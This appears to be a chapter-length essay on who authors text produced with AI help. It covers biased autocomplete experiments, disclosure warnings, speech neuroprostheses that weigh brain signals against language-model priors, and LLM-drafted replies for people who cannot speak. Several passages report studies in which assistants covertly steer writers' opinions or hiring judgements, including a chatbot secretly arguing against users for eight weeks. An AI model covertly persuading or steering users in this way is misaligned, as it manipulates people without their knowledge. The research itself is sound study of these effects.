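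The third explanation, biased scanning, is that the suggestions keep one side's points in front of her as she writes, so when someone later asks for her opinion, empty shopfronts come to mind more easily than quieter streets. The shift in her opinion would depend on which points she has been thinking about, whether or not she accepted the suggested words, and should fade as those points become harder to recall.

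Dissonance and self-perception have trouble accounting for the refusers, because both explanations start from what the writer has written. Someone who accepted no suggestions has none of the assistant's words to reconcile with her beliefs or to draw conclusions from. The explanations could still apply if the suggestions changed what she typed herself, and the writing sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed suggest that this happens. Comparing the refusers' essays with those of people who wrote without the assistant would check this. If the refusers' essays were no more favourable to testing, neither explanation would apply to them.

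The list didn't work as well as the autocomplete, which is a problem for biased scanning if having the arguments in mind is all that matters. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, easier access to the information can't be the full explanation. But someone who reads a list once and then writes an essay may forget or ignore most of it. Autocomplete offers an argument in the middle of a sentence, when the writer is looking for one, and fits it to what she has just typed, so she has to consider it, if only for a moment. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that passive exposure alone explains the shift, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people shift because they weigh up and develop one side's arguments as they write.

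The failed warnings fit this active version of biased scanning best. A person who learns that a biased program suggested a point about cruel and unusual punishment still remembers the point. Dissonance and self-perception both imply that a warning should help, at least if the writer blames the program for what she wrote. But most participants denied that the program had influenced them, and someone who believes she wasn't influenced has no reason to discount her own essay. All three processes could operate at once, in different people or in the same person.

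### An assistant built to counter a stereotype

The same kind of influence could serve a purpose that many people would approve of. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 people in the United States assess two applicants for a financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John", who had matched qualifications. Participants read both résumés and then, with the résumés off the screen, wrote about 150 words on each applicant with autocomplete from GPT-4o.

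The assistant's suggestions about John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group got neutral suggestions, a second got phrases that presented her as warm and friendly, and a third got ones that presented her as confident, analytical or competitive. If a participant was writing something critical of her, the third group's assistant offered a criticism that fit the same image, for example that she takes charge too much.

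Participants accepted 73% of the suggestions they saw for Jennifer, and accepted text made up 39% of the words in her evaluations. As the researchers intended, the second group's evaluations contained more words about warmth and the third group's contained more about competence.

The effects on decisions were less consistent. With neutral suggestions, participants offered Jennifer $984 less than John on average. With suggestions about competence, the gap was $356, too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and colleagues describe this as eliminating the gap, but detecting a gap in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. The gap was also smaller with the warm suggestions ($671) than with the neutral ones, which is odd if stereotyped wording lowers a woman's pay. Most participants in every group hired John. The share who hired Jennifer ranged from about 40% with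 the warm suggestions to 45% with the competent ones, a difference that could also be due to chance.

However, fewer people in the competent group chose Jennifer when asked whom they would enjoy working with (126, compared with 149 in the neutral group). Liu and colleagues think this may be the backlash that women often face when they come across as assertive.

The study provides a little evidence about the mechanism. Participants rated the applicants with their own written evaluations displayed at the top of the page, so they could have inferred their opinions from what they had written, as self-perception theory suggests. One participant said they hired Jennifer because they had found themselves "leaning more towards her side of the scale" in the earlier ratings. However, people who accepted more suggestions did not consistently offer Jennifer more money or hire her more often. This resembles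 the result for people who refused suggestions in Williams-Ceci's experiment, but it is weak evidence because the effects on pay and hiring were small.

The researchers gave the model an altered version of Jennifer's résumé, in which her internship supervisor's letter put more stress on competence or on warmth. Participants had read the original and were working from memory. This matters for authorship because an evaluator who accepted "courageous in tackling hard tasks" could easily have taken it for something she remembered from the résumé. Most participants did not realise that the assistant was steering how they described Jennifer, and many praised it as helpful.

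### When warnings work on chatbots

Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with ChatGPT. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view over three rounds, without deception.

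Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The remaining half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of that group also read about the political donations and remarks of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

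Without a message, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The stronger partisan warning reduced the model's effect by 28%, to 0.86 points, and the milder one reduced it by 23%, to 0.93. The results with both partisan warnings also differed from those with the general notice about bias.

The content of a warning therefore seems to matter. A general notice doesn't specify what the reader should be careful about, whereas a partisan one gives her a reason to resist in a particular direction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides further evidence from a test of two kinds of disclosure on 60 UK policy issues. A simple label made little difference, but a card that revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and printed its actual instructions reduced persuasion on every issue.

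In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Even telling them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, although the estimate is also consistent with a moderate reduction. The effect depended mainly on factual evidence, which can convince people even when they know why someone is presenting it.

People can also answer back in a conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that participants who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. By contrast, those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine.

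Autocomplete gives writers even less reason to argue with a suggestion, because a writer who disagrees can just keep typing and rarely needs to work out what was wrong with it. That could be why the warnings failed in Williams-Ceci's experiment, though their vaguer wording could also explain it. Adding a specific, partisan warning to a writing assistant would test both explanations. Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings may need to appear beside the suggestions, while the person is writing.

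### Eight weeks of covert argument

A longer experiment gives the best reason to doubt that hidden influence has much effect in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

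Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in ordinary life.

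Part of that criticism applies to the essay experiments too. Every participant had to write about a contested issue, but most email is about other things. If millions of people used a biased assistant to write email, the average effect on their politics might be as small as the one Velez and colleagues found.

But the difference between chatting and writing could matter a good deal. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax can read the answer without taking a position, while someone writing about fracking has to take one, and the assistant supplies words as she does. If people's opinions shift because of what they write, the covert chatbot experiment left out the main cause. The chatbot may also have had few opportunities to influence people, depending on how often economic policy came up in eight weeks of ordinary use. In the 2023 experiment, writing a single short post with a biased assistant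 moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, several times the effect of the covert chatbot.

The two results are compatible if the influence depends on a person writing about the issue. The average user would then have little to worry about. The woman writing to her council about the high street would have more reason to worry, and in a text like hers it matters whose claim it is. A fairer test would give people biased autocomplete in their own email for eight weeks.

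### What her agreement proves

Suppose the councillor writes back and the woman, after thinking it over, says that she does believe the closure will drive small shops out of business. Her reply would normally be good evidence that the email expressed her own view, but it is weaker evidence if the assistant helped persuade her.

For example, suppose that, without an assistant, 80% of people who already held the strong view would affirm it the next day, as would 20% of people who had held only the milder one. Someone who already held the strong view is then four times as likely to affirm it as someone who held the milder one. If writing with the assistant raises the 20% to 40%, they are only twice as likely. Affirming the view is still evidence that the program expressed what the writer already believed rather than changed it, but the evidence is much weaker.

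Her new belief can still be her own. People often get opinions from newspapers and neighbours, and one common test of whether someone owns a claim is whether they endorse it on reflection. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A biased writing assistant has elements of both. The woman can read each reason it offers, but she can't see that someone has set it to argue for only one side. Her agreement would carry more weight if she had also looked at the case for the other side.

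A record from before the suggestions appeared would be better evidence of what she thought at the time. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had such a record for each participant in their second experiment because they had asked for participants' views weeks earlier. Naaman makes one by writing down his thoughts before he turns to AI. That way, he told Science News Explores, "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". The woman had typed only "The closure" before the suggestion appeared, which doesn't show what she thought the closure would do.

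## How a speech neuroprosthesis turns brain signals into words

The woman writing to her council typed "The closure" herself before her email program suggested anything, but Casey Harrell's device works out every word from his brain activity. Software therefore has a part in all his sentences, including those that come out exactly as he meant them. The system, which Card and colleagues built for him, works in several steps, and a claim can change at most of them.

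### From electrodes to a sentence

Harrell's 256 electrodes pick up the electrical activity of brain cells. Every 20 milliseconds, the computer counts how often the voltage at each electrode crossed a threshold, which is a sign that a nearby cell fired. It also measures the strength of each electrode's signal in the range of frequencies that such firing produces.

A neural network turns these 512 numbers into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Every 80 milliseconds, it gives a probability to each of 39 English phonemes, to silence and to a "blank", meaning no new sound. If Harrell attempts the first sound of "cat", for example, the network might give most of the probability to "k" and some to "g".

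Next, a search program looks for word sequences that fit those probabilities, using a vocabulary of more than 125,000 English words. It uses a beam search, as Gmail's Smart Compose does, but each candidate also has to fit the brain signal. The prior at this stage comes from an n-gram model, a simple language model that estimates how likely each word is from the few words before it. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (Cinà, 2026) used an earlier decoder that the researchers had released. That decoder's n-gram model uses the two preceding words, and its probabilities come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Its prior therefore reflects what people write on the web more than how Harrell talks.

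Words appear on Harrell's screen about a fifth of a second after he tries to say them. When he stops, the device reprocesses the whole utterance. It runs the phoneme network again, repeats the search with a fuller n-gram model, and uses a large language model to rescore the candidates by how plausible each one is as English. The finished sentence can therefore differ from the one Harrell watched appear. This reprocessing typically takes 1.8 seconds with the newest version of the network, or about 5 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more, and the language models take up nearly all of that time.

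He can then correct it using his eyes or a cursor that he moves by imagining hand movements. He can also rate its accuracy and have it read out or typed into his computer. For an unusual word, he can switch to a spelling mode and attempt one letter at a time. The system has a profanity filter, which he can turn off.

When Harrell rates a sentence as correct, the system also uses it to retrain the phoneme network. Some of this retraining happens during the day, so that the network can keep up with slow changes in the signal. The researchers also trained new versions on everything he had confirmed, along with sentences they had asked him to say.

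This gives his confirmations a lasting effect. Suppose he tries to say "can't", the screen shows "can", and he marks the sentence correct because he is in a hurry. The network now has an example that labels the brain activity for "can't" as "can". One slip would make little difference among roughly 100,000 correct sentences, but if he often let such errors through, the network could learn to prefer the wrong word, even before a language model processes its output. Harrell knew that the system learned from his ratings, which gave him a reason to be careful, and he told the researchers that he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences.

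### Weighing the signal against the prior

The device has to combine two kinds of evidence: how well a sentence fits the brain signal, and how likely anyone is to say it. In a simplified form, it chooses the words W with the highest value of

log P(signal | W) + α log P(W)

P(signal | W) is the probability of recording this brain activity if the user is trying to say the words W. P(W) is the prior. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and α sets the prior's weight. At α = 0 the prior has no effect, at α = 1 it is used unchanged, and above 1 it gets extra weight.

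Suppose Harrell wants to tell a colleague "I can't come on Friday", and his attempt at "can't" produces an unclear signal. The signal fits "can't" better than "can", by 0.6 to 0.4. But "I can come" is more common than "I can't come" in the language model's training text, so the prior favours "can" by 0.75 to 0.25.

At α = 1, "can't" scores 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and "can" scores 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. "Can" therefore has a probability of 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3, and the device prints "I can come on Friday". The colleague reads this even though Harrell meant "can't" and his signal favoured it.

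| α | Score for "can't" | Score for "can" | The device prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | can't |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | can't |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | can |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.23 | can |

The two words tie when 3^α = 1.5, at an α of about 0.37. Below that, the device prints Harrell's "can't". If the signal were clearer and favoured "can't" by 0.95 to 0.05, the device would print "can't" even at α = 1.

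Keeping α low can make the device less accurate. If it records exactly this unclear signal 300 times and the probabilities are accurate, Harrell meant "can" 200 times and "can't" 100 times. A device that always prints "can" gets 200 right, while one that follows the signal alone prints "can't" every time and gets only 100 right. The prior doubles the accuracy, but the device gets every "can't" wrong. This tradeoff will benefit a user who mostly says what other people say more than one who often says something unusual.

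Real systems use rules of this kind. In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, Metzger and colleagues (2022) had a participant spell sentences letter by letter. They applied a weight, α, to the prior because they assumed it would otherwise be too strong. They also adjusted the score for length, as Smart Compose does.

The decoder that Cinà used seems to do the reverse. It multiplies the phoneme network's score by 0.3 and leaves the n-gram score unchanged, which is equivalent to an α of about 3.3. The network's score probably exaggerates how much the signal reveals, because it adds up evidence from many neighbouring moments as if each were independent. The low weight compensates for this, so the prior doesn't necessarily dominate as it would in the invented example.

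Researchers choose such weights by trying several values on practice sentences and keeping the one that produces the fewest wrong words. This measure counts every wrong word equally, whether the system prints "can" for "can't" or "a" for "the".

The prior also depends on how much of the conversation the language model takes into account. In Cinà's tests, the large language models rated each candidate sentence on its own. If the colleague had just asked "Why aren't you coming on Friday?", a model given that question would assign "can't" a much higher probability than "can". *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) makes the general point that a decoder with information about the topic has a better prior. Including the question would probably have produced the sentence Harrell intended. But the question would also have partly influenced his answer, and a question can suggest the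 wrong answer as easily as the right one.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the language model

All the best speech implants depend heavily on priors, according to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*. In an early system that Moses and colleagues reported in 2021, adding a language model cut the median word error rate by 35 percentage points. The word error rate is the number of words a device gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person was trying to say.

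Processing the same brain activity differently can change many of the words a speech neuroprosthesis produces. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett and colleagues (2023) report that their device got about 24% of words wrong when a participant used it live. When they later reprocessed the same recordings with an improved language model and an adjustment for changes in the signal during the day, the error rate fell to 11.8%. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) similarly attributes much of the progress on a widely used test, the Brain-to-Text benchmark, to better language modelling rather than better ways of extracting information from the signal.

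In these tests, the researchers knew what the participant was trying to say, and the error rate fell because the language model brought the output closer to it. It would therefore be a mistake to call the model the real author of the words it adds. When it guesses correctly, it helps the participant say what they want, as a person might by finishing a friend's mumbled sentence. But a wrong guess from the model reads just as well as a right one.

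Cinà's results help show what each stage contributes. The recordings came from Harrell, whom the research papers call T15, and consisted of 1,397 sentences that the researchers already knew. For each sentence, the search produced up to 100 candidates. The correct sentence was among them 89% of the time and ranked first 68% of the time.

Rescoring then made a fairly small difference. On the 978 sentences that Cinà kept for the final test, the search alone got 8.1% of words wrong. OPT-6.7b, the large language model that the benchmark's own software uses, lowered this to 7.8%, or 7.2% when Cinà also readjusted the weight of the brain signal. The large model can only choose from sentences that the search has already found to fit the signal reasonably well, so it has much less freedom than a chatbot drafting a reply and can't help when the correct sentence isn't on the list.

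Reranking the search's candidate sentences can still replace a correct sentence with a wrong one. Cinà also tested Jev, a commercial model that is designed to pick from a fixed set of answers and is not part of Harrell's device. Used alone, Jev picked the correct sentence 67.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the search ranked it first. Jev picked a different sentence from the search's first choice in 28% of cases, but was correct in only about a quarter of those. These figures imply that it corrected between 7% and 8% of all the sentences and replaced about as many correct ones with wrong ones. Combining Jev's choices with the decoder's own score worked better and reduced the word error rate to 7.5%.

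Jev was instructed to choose the most fluent sentence. Cinà acknowledges that this could favour fluency over correctness, but when the correct sentence and the most fluent one differed, Jev picked the correct one more often. A device that treats natural English as what the user meant does the most harm to someone who speaks in fragments, jokes or dialect.

The vocabulary is another kind of prior, since the device gives every word outside it a probability of zero. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) argues that accuracy scores hide this problem because researchers usually calculate them only for words that a device supports. In the paper's example, a user may want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. A device that recognises 50 of them perfectly scores 100% on its own vocabulary, yet the user can say only 5%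 of the words they want. A device that supports all 1,000 and gets half of them right scores 50%, but lets the user say ten times as many of the words they want.

The chance that a device conveys an intended word is the share of the user's words it supports multiplied by its accuracy on those words. Jayalath and colleagues assume for simplicity that people don't attempt words the device lacks. But a user might well try to say a friend's nickname that isn't in the vocabulary, and the device would then have to print something else. Harrell's device has a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words, which should cover nearly all ordinary English, and he can spell out the exceptions.

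### Nearly two years at home

When researchers showed Harrell sentences to say, his implant's newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In daily life, only 53.3% of his 183,060 sentences were right the first time. Press coverage has tended to lead with the best result, as in the headline of Constantin (2026), *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*.

Much of the gap arises because one figure is for words and the other is for whole sentences. His sentences at home averaged nearly 11 words. If a device gets each word right 99.2% of the time and its errors fall at random, about 92% of sentences of that length will have no errors.

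When Harrell tried to produce sound, the device was over 99% accurate on prompted sentences, at about 31 words a minute. At home he gradually switched to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. On prompted sentences, silent speech reached about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. At that accuracy, only about 68% of 11-word sentences would be fully correct. The lower figure partly reflects Harrell's choice to accept more errors in return for speed and comfort.

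Several other things may explain the rest. Most of the home use took place before the researchers installed the newest decoder, 600 days after the operation. Accuracy also varied with the topic and fell when he was tired. He often ran several sentences together, and the device counted each run as one sentence, so one mistake could keep a long passage from counting as correct. The longest passage it decoded without error had 215 words. Prompted sentences may also be easier because the speaker doesn't have to compose them and has no reason to change his mind halfway through.

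Card and colleagues also report that 92% of the home sentences were at least mostly correct, including the 12.9% that Harrell had corrected himself and the 26.1% that stayed "mostly correct". The remaining 7.7%, about 14,000 sentences, were incorrect.

Harrell said he chose "mostly correct" when at least about two-thirds of the words were right. He could also choose "one word wrong", but the published totals have no separate category for it, so the 26.1% probably includes those sentences. The errors in that group may range from "a" in place of "the" to a third of the words in a sentence. He rated the sentence about killer whales "mostly correct" rather than "one word wrong". Taken literally, that means two or three of its ten words were wrong, and "killer whales" would account for two.

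The published examples suggest that a listener can't judge a sentence's accuracy by how well it reads. Harrell marked the clearly garbled "very decision because you will see so many jokes" as mostly correct and "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect, though it is reasonable English. A listener would probably ask him what he meant by the first but might accept the second as something he had said.

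Nearly 47% of his sentences were wrong in some way when they first appeared. He corrected a little over a quarter of these, changing an average of 1.3 words in each, though he could have corrected more. Correction takes time because he selects each on-screen button by looking at it for half a second to a second. He may have corrected only the sentences that were almost right or that mattered, and otherwise repeated himself, or moved on if the listener had understood. He also decided which sentences to play aloud or paste into an email, so he could leave a faulty one on the screen.

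All of these percentages are based on Harrell's own ratings. In the prompted sessions, researchers could compare the output with the sentence they had shown him. At home, nobody else knew what he meant to say, and silent speech left no sound to check. Card and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't verify his ratings independently.

His strictness about small errors would have made the device seem less accurate than it was. But he rated each sentence after reading it, and people don't always remember their exact words. If he had meant "I'd rather not" and the screen showed "I don't want to", he might have accepted it as what he said. The device would then have changed the tone of his refusal, and the accuracy figures would not have shown it. More controlled tests, including ones that give the decoder noise instead of brain activity, can reveal some of what a user's own ratings miss.

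A user who can still speak a little may be able to provide a better check. In September 2026, Paradromics (2026), which makes a fully implanted wireless device, announced that its first participant had used the device to say sentences of her own choosing. She is a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease, and her husband can often still understand her speech. Her first free sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say", and the company reports that it came out exactly as she intended. The company also found distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech, which a device might use to avoid broadcasting private thoughts. The announcement describes successes but gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how often the device gets her words wrong.

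### Voices produced without a language model

The experimental "brain-to-voice" system, which Harrell has also used, produces speech without first producing text. Wairagkar and colleagues (2025), in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, used the same 256 electrodes but trained a decoder to estimate the sound of his speech instead of his words. *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* (2025) explains that the decoder extracts features such as pitch and voicing, the vibration that distinguishes "z" from "s". A speech synthesiser then turns these features into speech in a voice like his old one.

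This system has no list of permitted words and no language model to favour the likely ones. Naddaf (2025) reports that Harrell could say words that had not appeared in the decoder's training data. Sergey Stavisky, who led the work, told UC Davis that decoding speech into text is like text messaging and that the new system, which produces sound almost instantly, is more like a voice call.

Direct synthesis also let Harrell change his intonation, stress particular words and sing short melodies. Text leaves out intonation and stress. The sentences that Card and colleagues print have no punctuation, and when the text system reads one aloud, the software determines how it sounds. "You're coming on Friday" can be a statement or a question, depending on intonation, and stressing "you're" or "Friday" changes what the speaker is drawing attention to.

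People often couldn't understand him, though. Listeners matched every recording to the right sentence when they had six to choose from, but got 43.75% of the words wrong when they had to write down what they heard without any options.

The difference between these two tests helps show that removing the language model from the device makes listeners rely more on their own prior expectations. Listeners who know that a recording must be one of six sentences need only a few recognisable sounds to identify it. Their expectations make up for a poor signal, as the language model does in Harrell's text system.

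This changes the kind of mistake people have to deal with. If Harrell's "can't" comes out blurred, his colleague can ask him to repeat it, but if the text system prints "can", she has no reason to ask. She might also mishear the blurred word as "can", because she expects people to say they can come. But that is an ordinary misunderstanding, and it doesn't leave a written sentence in his name that means the opposite of what he intended.

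Direct decoders can also produce the wrong word, because one clear but wrong sound may be enough to turn one English word into another. Some have also been very restrictive. Angrick and colleagues (2024), in *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface*, built a direct system that learned the brain activity for whole words and could not produce any word outside its training set. It had no language model, but its tiny vocabulary limited the user more than a language model would have.

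Text systems can work without a separate language model. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) describes one that converts brain activity directly into letters. Because no dictionary corrects its output, some of its mistakes should appear as misspellings, which are easier to spot than wrong words spelled correctly. Even this approach may not completely remove the bias toward likely text, since a network trained on English sentences can learn which letters usually follow which.

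A system that turns brain signals directly into speech gives the user no draft to check, so it must also stay silent when the user isn't trying to talk. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* reports that Wairagkar's system produced little false speech when the user coughed or when other people were talking nearby.

Newer results suggest that direct voices are becoming much easier to understand. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (November 2026) described work the UC Davis team was about to present at a neuroscience conference. When the researchers reanalysed the data, word intelligibility rose to 94%. They also restored tone and pitch for a second participant, a 58-year-old trained singer with ALS, who sang a musical scale. Outside experts said the system still needed real-time tests. Such tests matter because a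 user who hears a clearer voice may speak differently, and because a reanalysis can use methods too slow for conversation.

If the improvement holds up in live use, someone like Harrell could talk to his family with far less help from a language model. He would still want text for his job and email, but his readers couldn't use tone of voice or blurred sounds to notice that the device may have guessed.

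## Replies composed by a model for people who cannot speak

Casey Harrell's device predicts which words he is trying to say, so each prediction is either right or wrong. Some newer tools for people who cannot speak suggest a reply before the user has tried to say anything. The user then decides whether the reply is acceptable, but may not have had a sentence in mind to compare it with.

These tools are a form of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which covers tools and methods that help people who cannot rely on natural speech. Software transcribes what the other person says, and a language model drafts several replies. The user picks one with an eye tracker, a switch or a brain implant, and a synthetic voice, sometimes a copy of the user's former voice, speaks it.

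The model bases its replies largely on the other person's question, whereas Harrell's device decodes words from his brain activity. The user then chooses a reply. If the screen shows four, he can say any of them quickly, but he has to type anything else.

### Bradford Smith's replies

Bradford Smith, who has ALS, was the third person to receive a Neuralink brain implant and the first recipient who could not speak. Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI* quotes his explanation of how it works. The implant's 1,024 electrodes pick up the firing of brain cells, and a laptop works out from this how he wants to move a cursor. Signals related to his tongue steer the cursor best, and he clicks by trying to clench his jaw. The implant does not decode words, so he has to type them or choose them on the screen. A commentary from the media company CAFE is therefore misleading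 when it describes Smith as thinking while an AI speaks for him.

When Smith answered questions about the implant on X in 2025, he typed some text and asked Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, to turn it into full answers. Readers noticed how polished the answers were, and he confirmed that he had used Grok. CAFE reports that he told MIT Technology Review, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." Röttger and colleagues tested something similar when they had models write paragraphs from people's bullet points.

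Smith helped create an app that listens to the people around him and offers him things to say, using Grok 3 and an AI copy of his old voice. When a friend needed a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. Both the idea and the wording came from Grok. If Smith passed the suggestion on, he contributed the judgment that it suited the friend and the moment, much like someone repeating another person's joke.

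The carrots are an easy case because a gift idea contains hardly any factual claim. Suppose a visitor asks Smith how he slept, and the app offers "Fine, thanks" and "Badly, I was in pain". Grok cannot determine which is true, but Smith can pick the true one if it is there. If he lay awake worrying about one of his children, neither reply is right. He can type the real answer while the visitor waits, or pick "Badly, I was in pain" and leave her with a false belief about his health. CAFE raises a more dangerous case, in which Smith tries to state his medical preferences and the model adds treatment details he never mentioned.

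Smith has gained a lot from these tools. Before the implant, he used an eye tracker that worked best in dark rooms. According to the news site TechRound, he can now pick a suggested reply in seconds, which shortens pauses that used to last minutes. "It is not perfect, but it keeps me in the conversation," he said of the app. CAFE argues that dismissing his replies as not really his would take away the agency he has fought to regain. That is a good reason to address the answer to Smith and not to Grok, but it doesn't establish that any given reply is what he would have said with more time.

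### Typing only the initials

Other tools save effort while leaving more of the message to the user. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, which researchers at Google and the Team Gleason Foundation developed for people who type with their eyes. People usually type fewer than 10 words a minute this way, while speech can reach 190.

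The user types the first letter of each word, for example "ishpitb" for "I saw him play in the bedroom". A language model uses the letters and the conversation so far to list the five most likely sentences. If the right one is there, the user selects it and the computer speaks it. Otherwise he can spell out part or all of a word, and the list updates. If a sentence has only one wrong word, such as "backyard" instead of "bedroom", he can select that word and see alternatives that begin with the same letter. He can also write any sentence by spelling out every word.

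In simulations with sentences of up to ten words, a model that had the earlier turns of the conversation found about two-thirds of the sentences from just the first letter of each word, about twice as many as it found without those turns.

Initials can leave out the most important part of a claim. "I can come on Friday" and "I can't come on Friday" both shorten to "iccof", so the model's ranking of the two depends entirely on its prior. If both sentences are on the list, the user can choose the right one, whereas Harrell could only correct his device after it had guessed.

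In simulation, an ideal user of SpeakFaster saved 65.7% of keystrokes, compared with 48.2% for an ordinary predictive keyboard. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives detailed results for two men with ALS who were experienced eye typists.

| Person and task | Usual keyboard (words per minute) | SpeakFaster (words per minute) |
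|---|---|---|
| First man, copying set sentences | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| First man, composing his own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Second man, everyday messages on his usual keyboard and test conversations on SpeakFaster | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The gains range from 29% to 61%, but the evidence is weak. The difference in the first man's own replies could be due to chance, and the second man's figures compare six months of daily life with 27 test phrases. Nineteen people without disabilities also tried SpeakFaster on a phone. They saved many keystrokes but were no faster overall, and about 10% slower when they composed their own replies.

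Reading suggestions takes time. The first man needed about 13 seconds to choose a phrase when copying and 21 seconds when composing. Since each of his keystrokes took between 3.5 and 5 seconds, he could have typed three to six letters in the time he spent choosing. The suggestions are therefore worth checking for him, but much less so for someone who can type a letter in half a second.

The effort of making each selection gives an eye typist a reason to accept a sentence that is nearly right. Changing "backyard" to "bedroom" takes several more selections. If he is tired and the place hardly matters to the story, he may let the word stand, and his listener will believe that the event happened outdoors.

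### A model trained on one man's conversations

Smith told MIT Technology Review that he would like a more personal model that "trains on my past writing and answers with my opinions and style". Imitating his style would affect only the wording, but to answer with his opinions, the model would have to predict what he would claim from what he has claimed before.

*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to this. Tobias Weinberg, the lead author, has used AAC for over a decade. He types on his phone and usually shows people the screen. For seven months he saved his side of every face-to-face conversation, except for a few things he preferred to keep private. The team then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on the 19,764 messages. They cut each message after every word and trained the model to supply the rest, so "hello, how are you?"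 produced one example that began with "hello," and another that began with "hello, how".

Weinberg then used the model for three months. It suggested how to continue what he was typing but, unlike Smith's app, had no access to what the other person had said. He is one user, and he was studying a tool he had helped build, so other people's experience may differ.

He accepted suggested words in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. In those messages he accepted 7.5 words on average, and in 114 of them he accepted the entire suggestion. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but his speed varied so much that Weinberg and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

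The model was most useful when he talked about his research. He once explained it to a Venezuelan acquaintance in a mixture of Spanish and English, typing only 8 of the 25 words himself, and felt that the result expressed the bilingual identity he wanted to project. The model did badly when the subject was specialised or he was in a hurry. While he was helping a friend debug code, it made things up or proposed irrelevant steps in 66 of 68 messages. In two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

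The model learned from messages that were more polite than Weinberg is with his friends. Once he knew that the app was saving his words, he found himself avoiding swearing, gossip and dark jokes, and he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team later filtered out another 269 messages as potentially offensive. Weinberg wanted this because he did not trust the model to swear at the right moment and preferred to do that himself. Smith's past writing probably has gaps too, since posts and emails may not show how he jokes with his children.

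Some suggestions were true but unwelcome. The model completed a story about Weinberg's family with details he had mentioned only once or twice, which impressed him but also felt invasive. It also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at work.

Under its hidden instruction, the model was not supposed to introduce new ideas, but it sometimes did. When Weinberg was describing another study, the model added that the researchers had "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say that, but it was accurate and he accepted it. Over time he noticed that the suggestions were steering him towards his own familiar patterns and vocabulary, whereas the opinionated assistants in earlier experiments steered writers towards a side that researchers had chosen.

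Even a model trained on a person's own writing could misrepresent him if he has changed his mind. If Smith had defended a policy for years and then come to doubt it, the model would keep producing defences of it in his style, and his friends would find the mistake hard to spot. Whether his past endorsement would make such a reply his own is a separate question.

### What users want from generated replies

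AAC users had mixed feelings about language models before Smith's app existed. *Aging Up AAC* (2024), a paper about communication apps for autistic adults, summarises a 2023 study by Valencia and colleagues in which users were enthusiastic but worried that the models could undermine their autonomy and affect how others saw them. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in the same study feared people would think them unable to communicate, or unwilling to make the effort.

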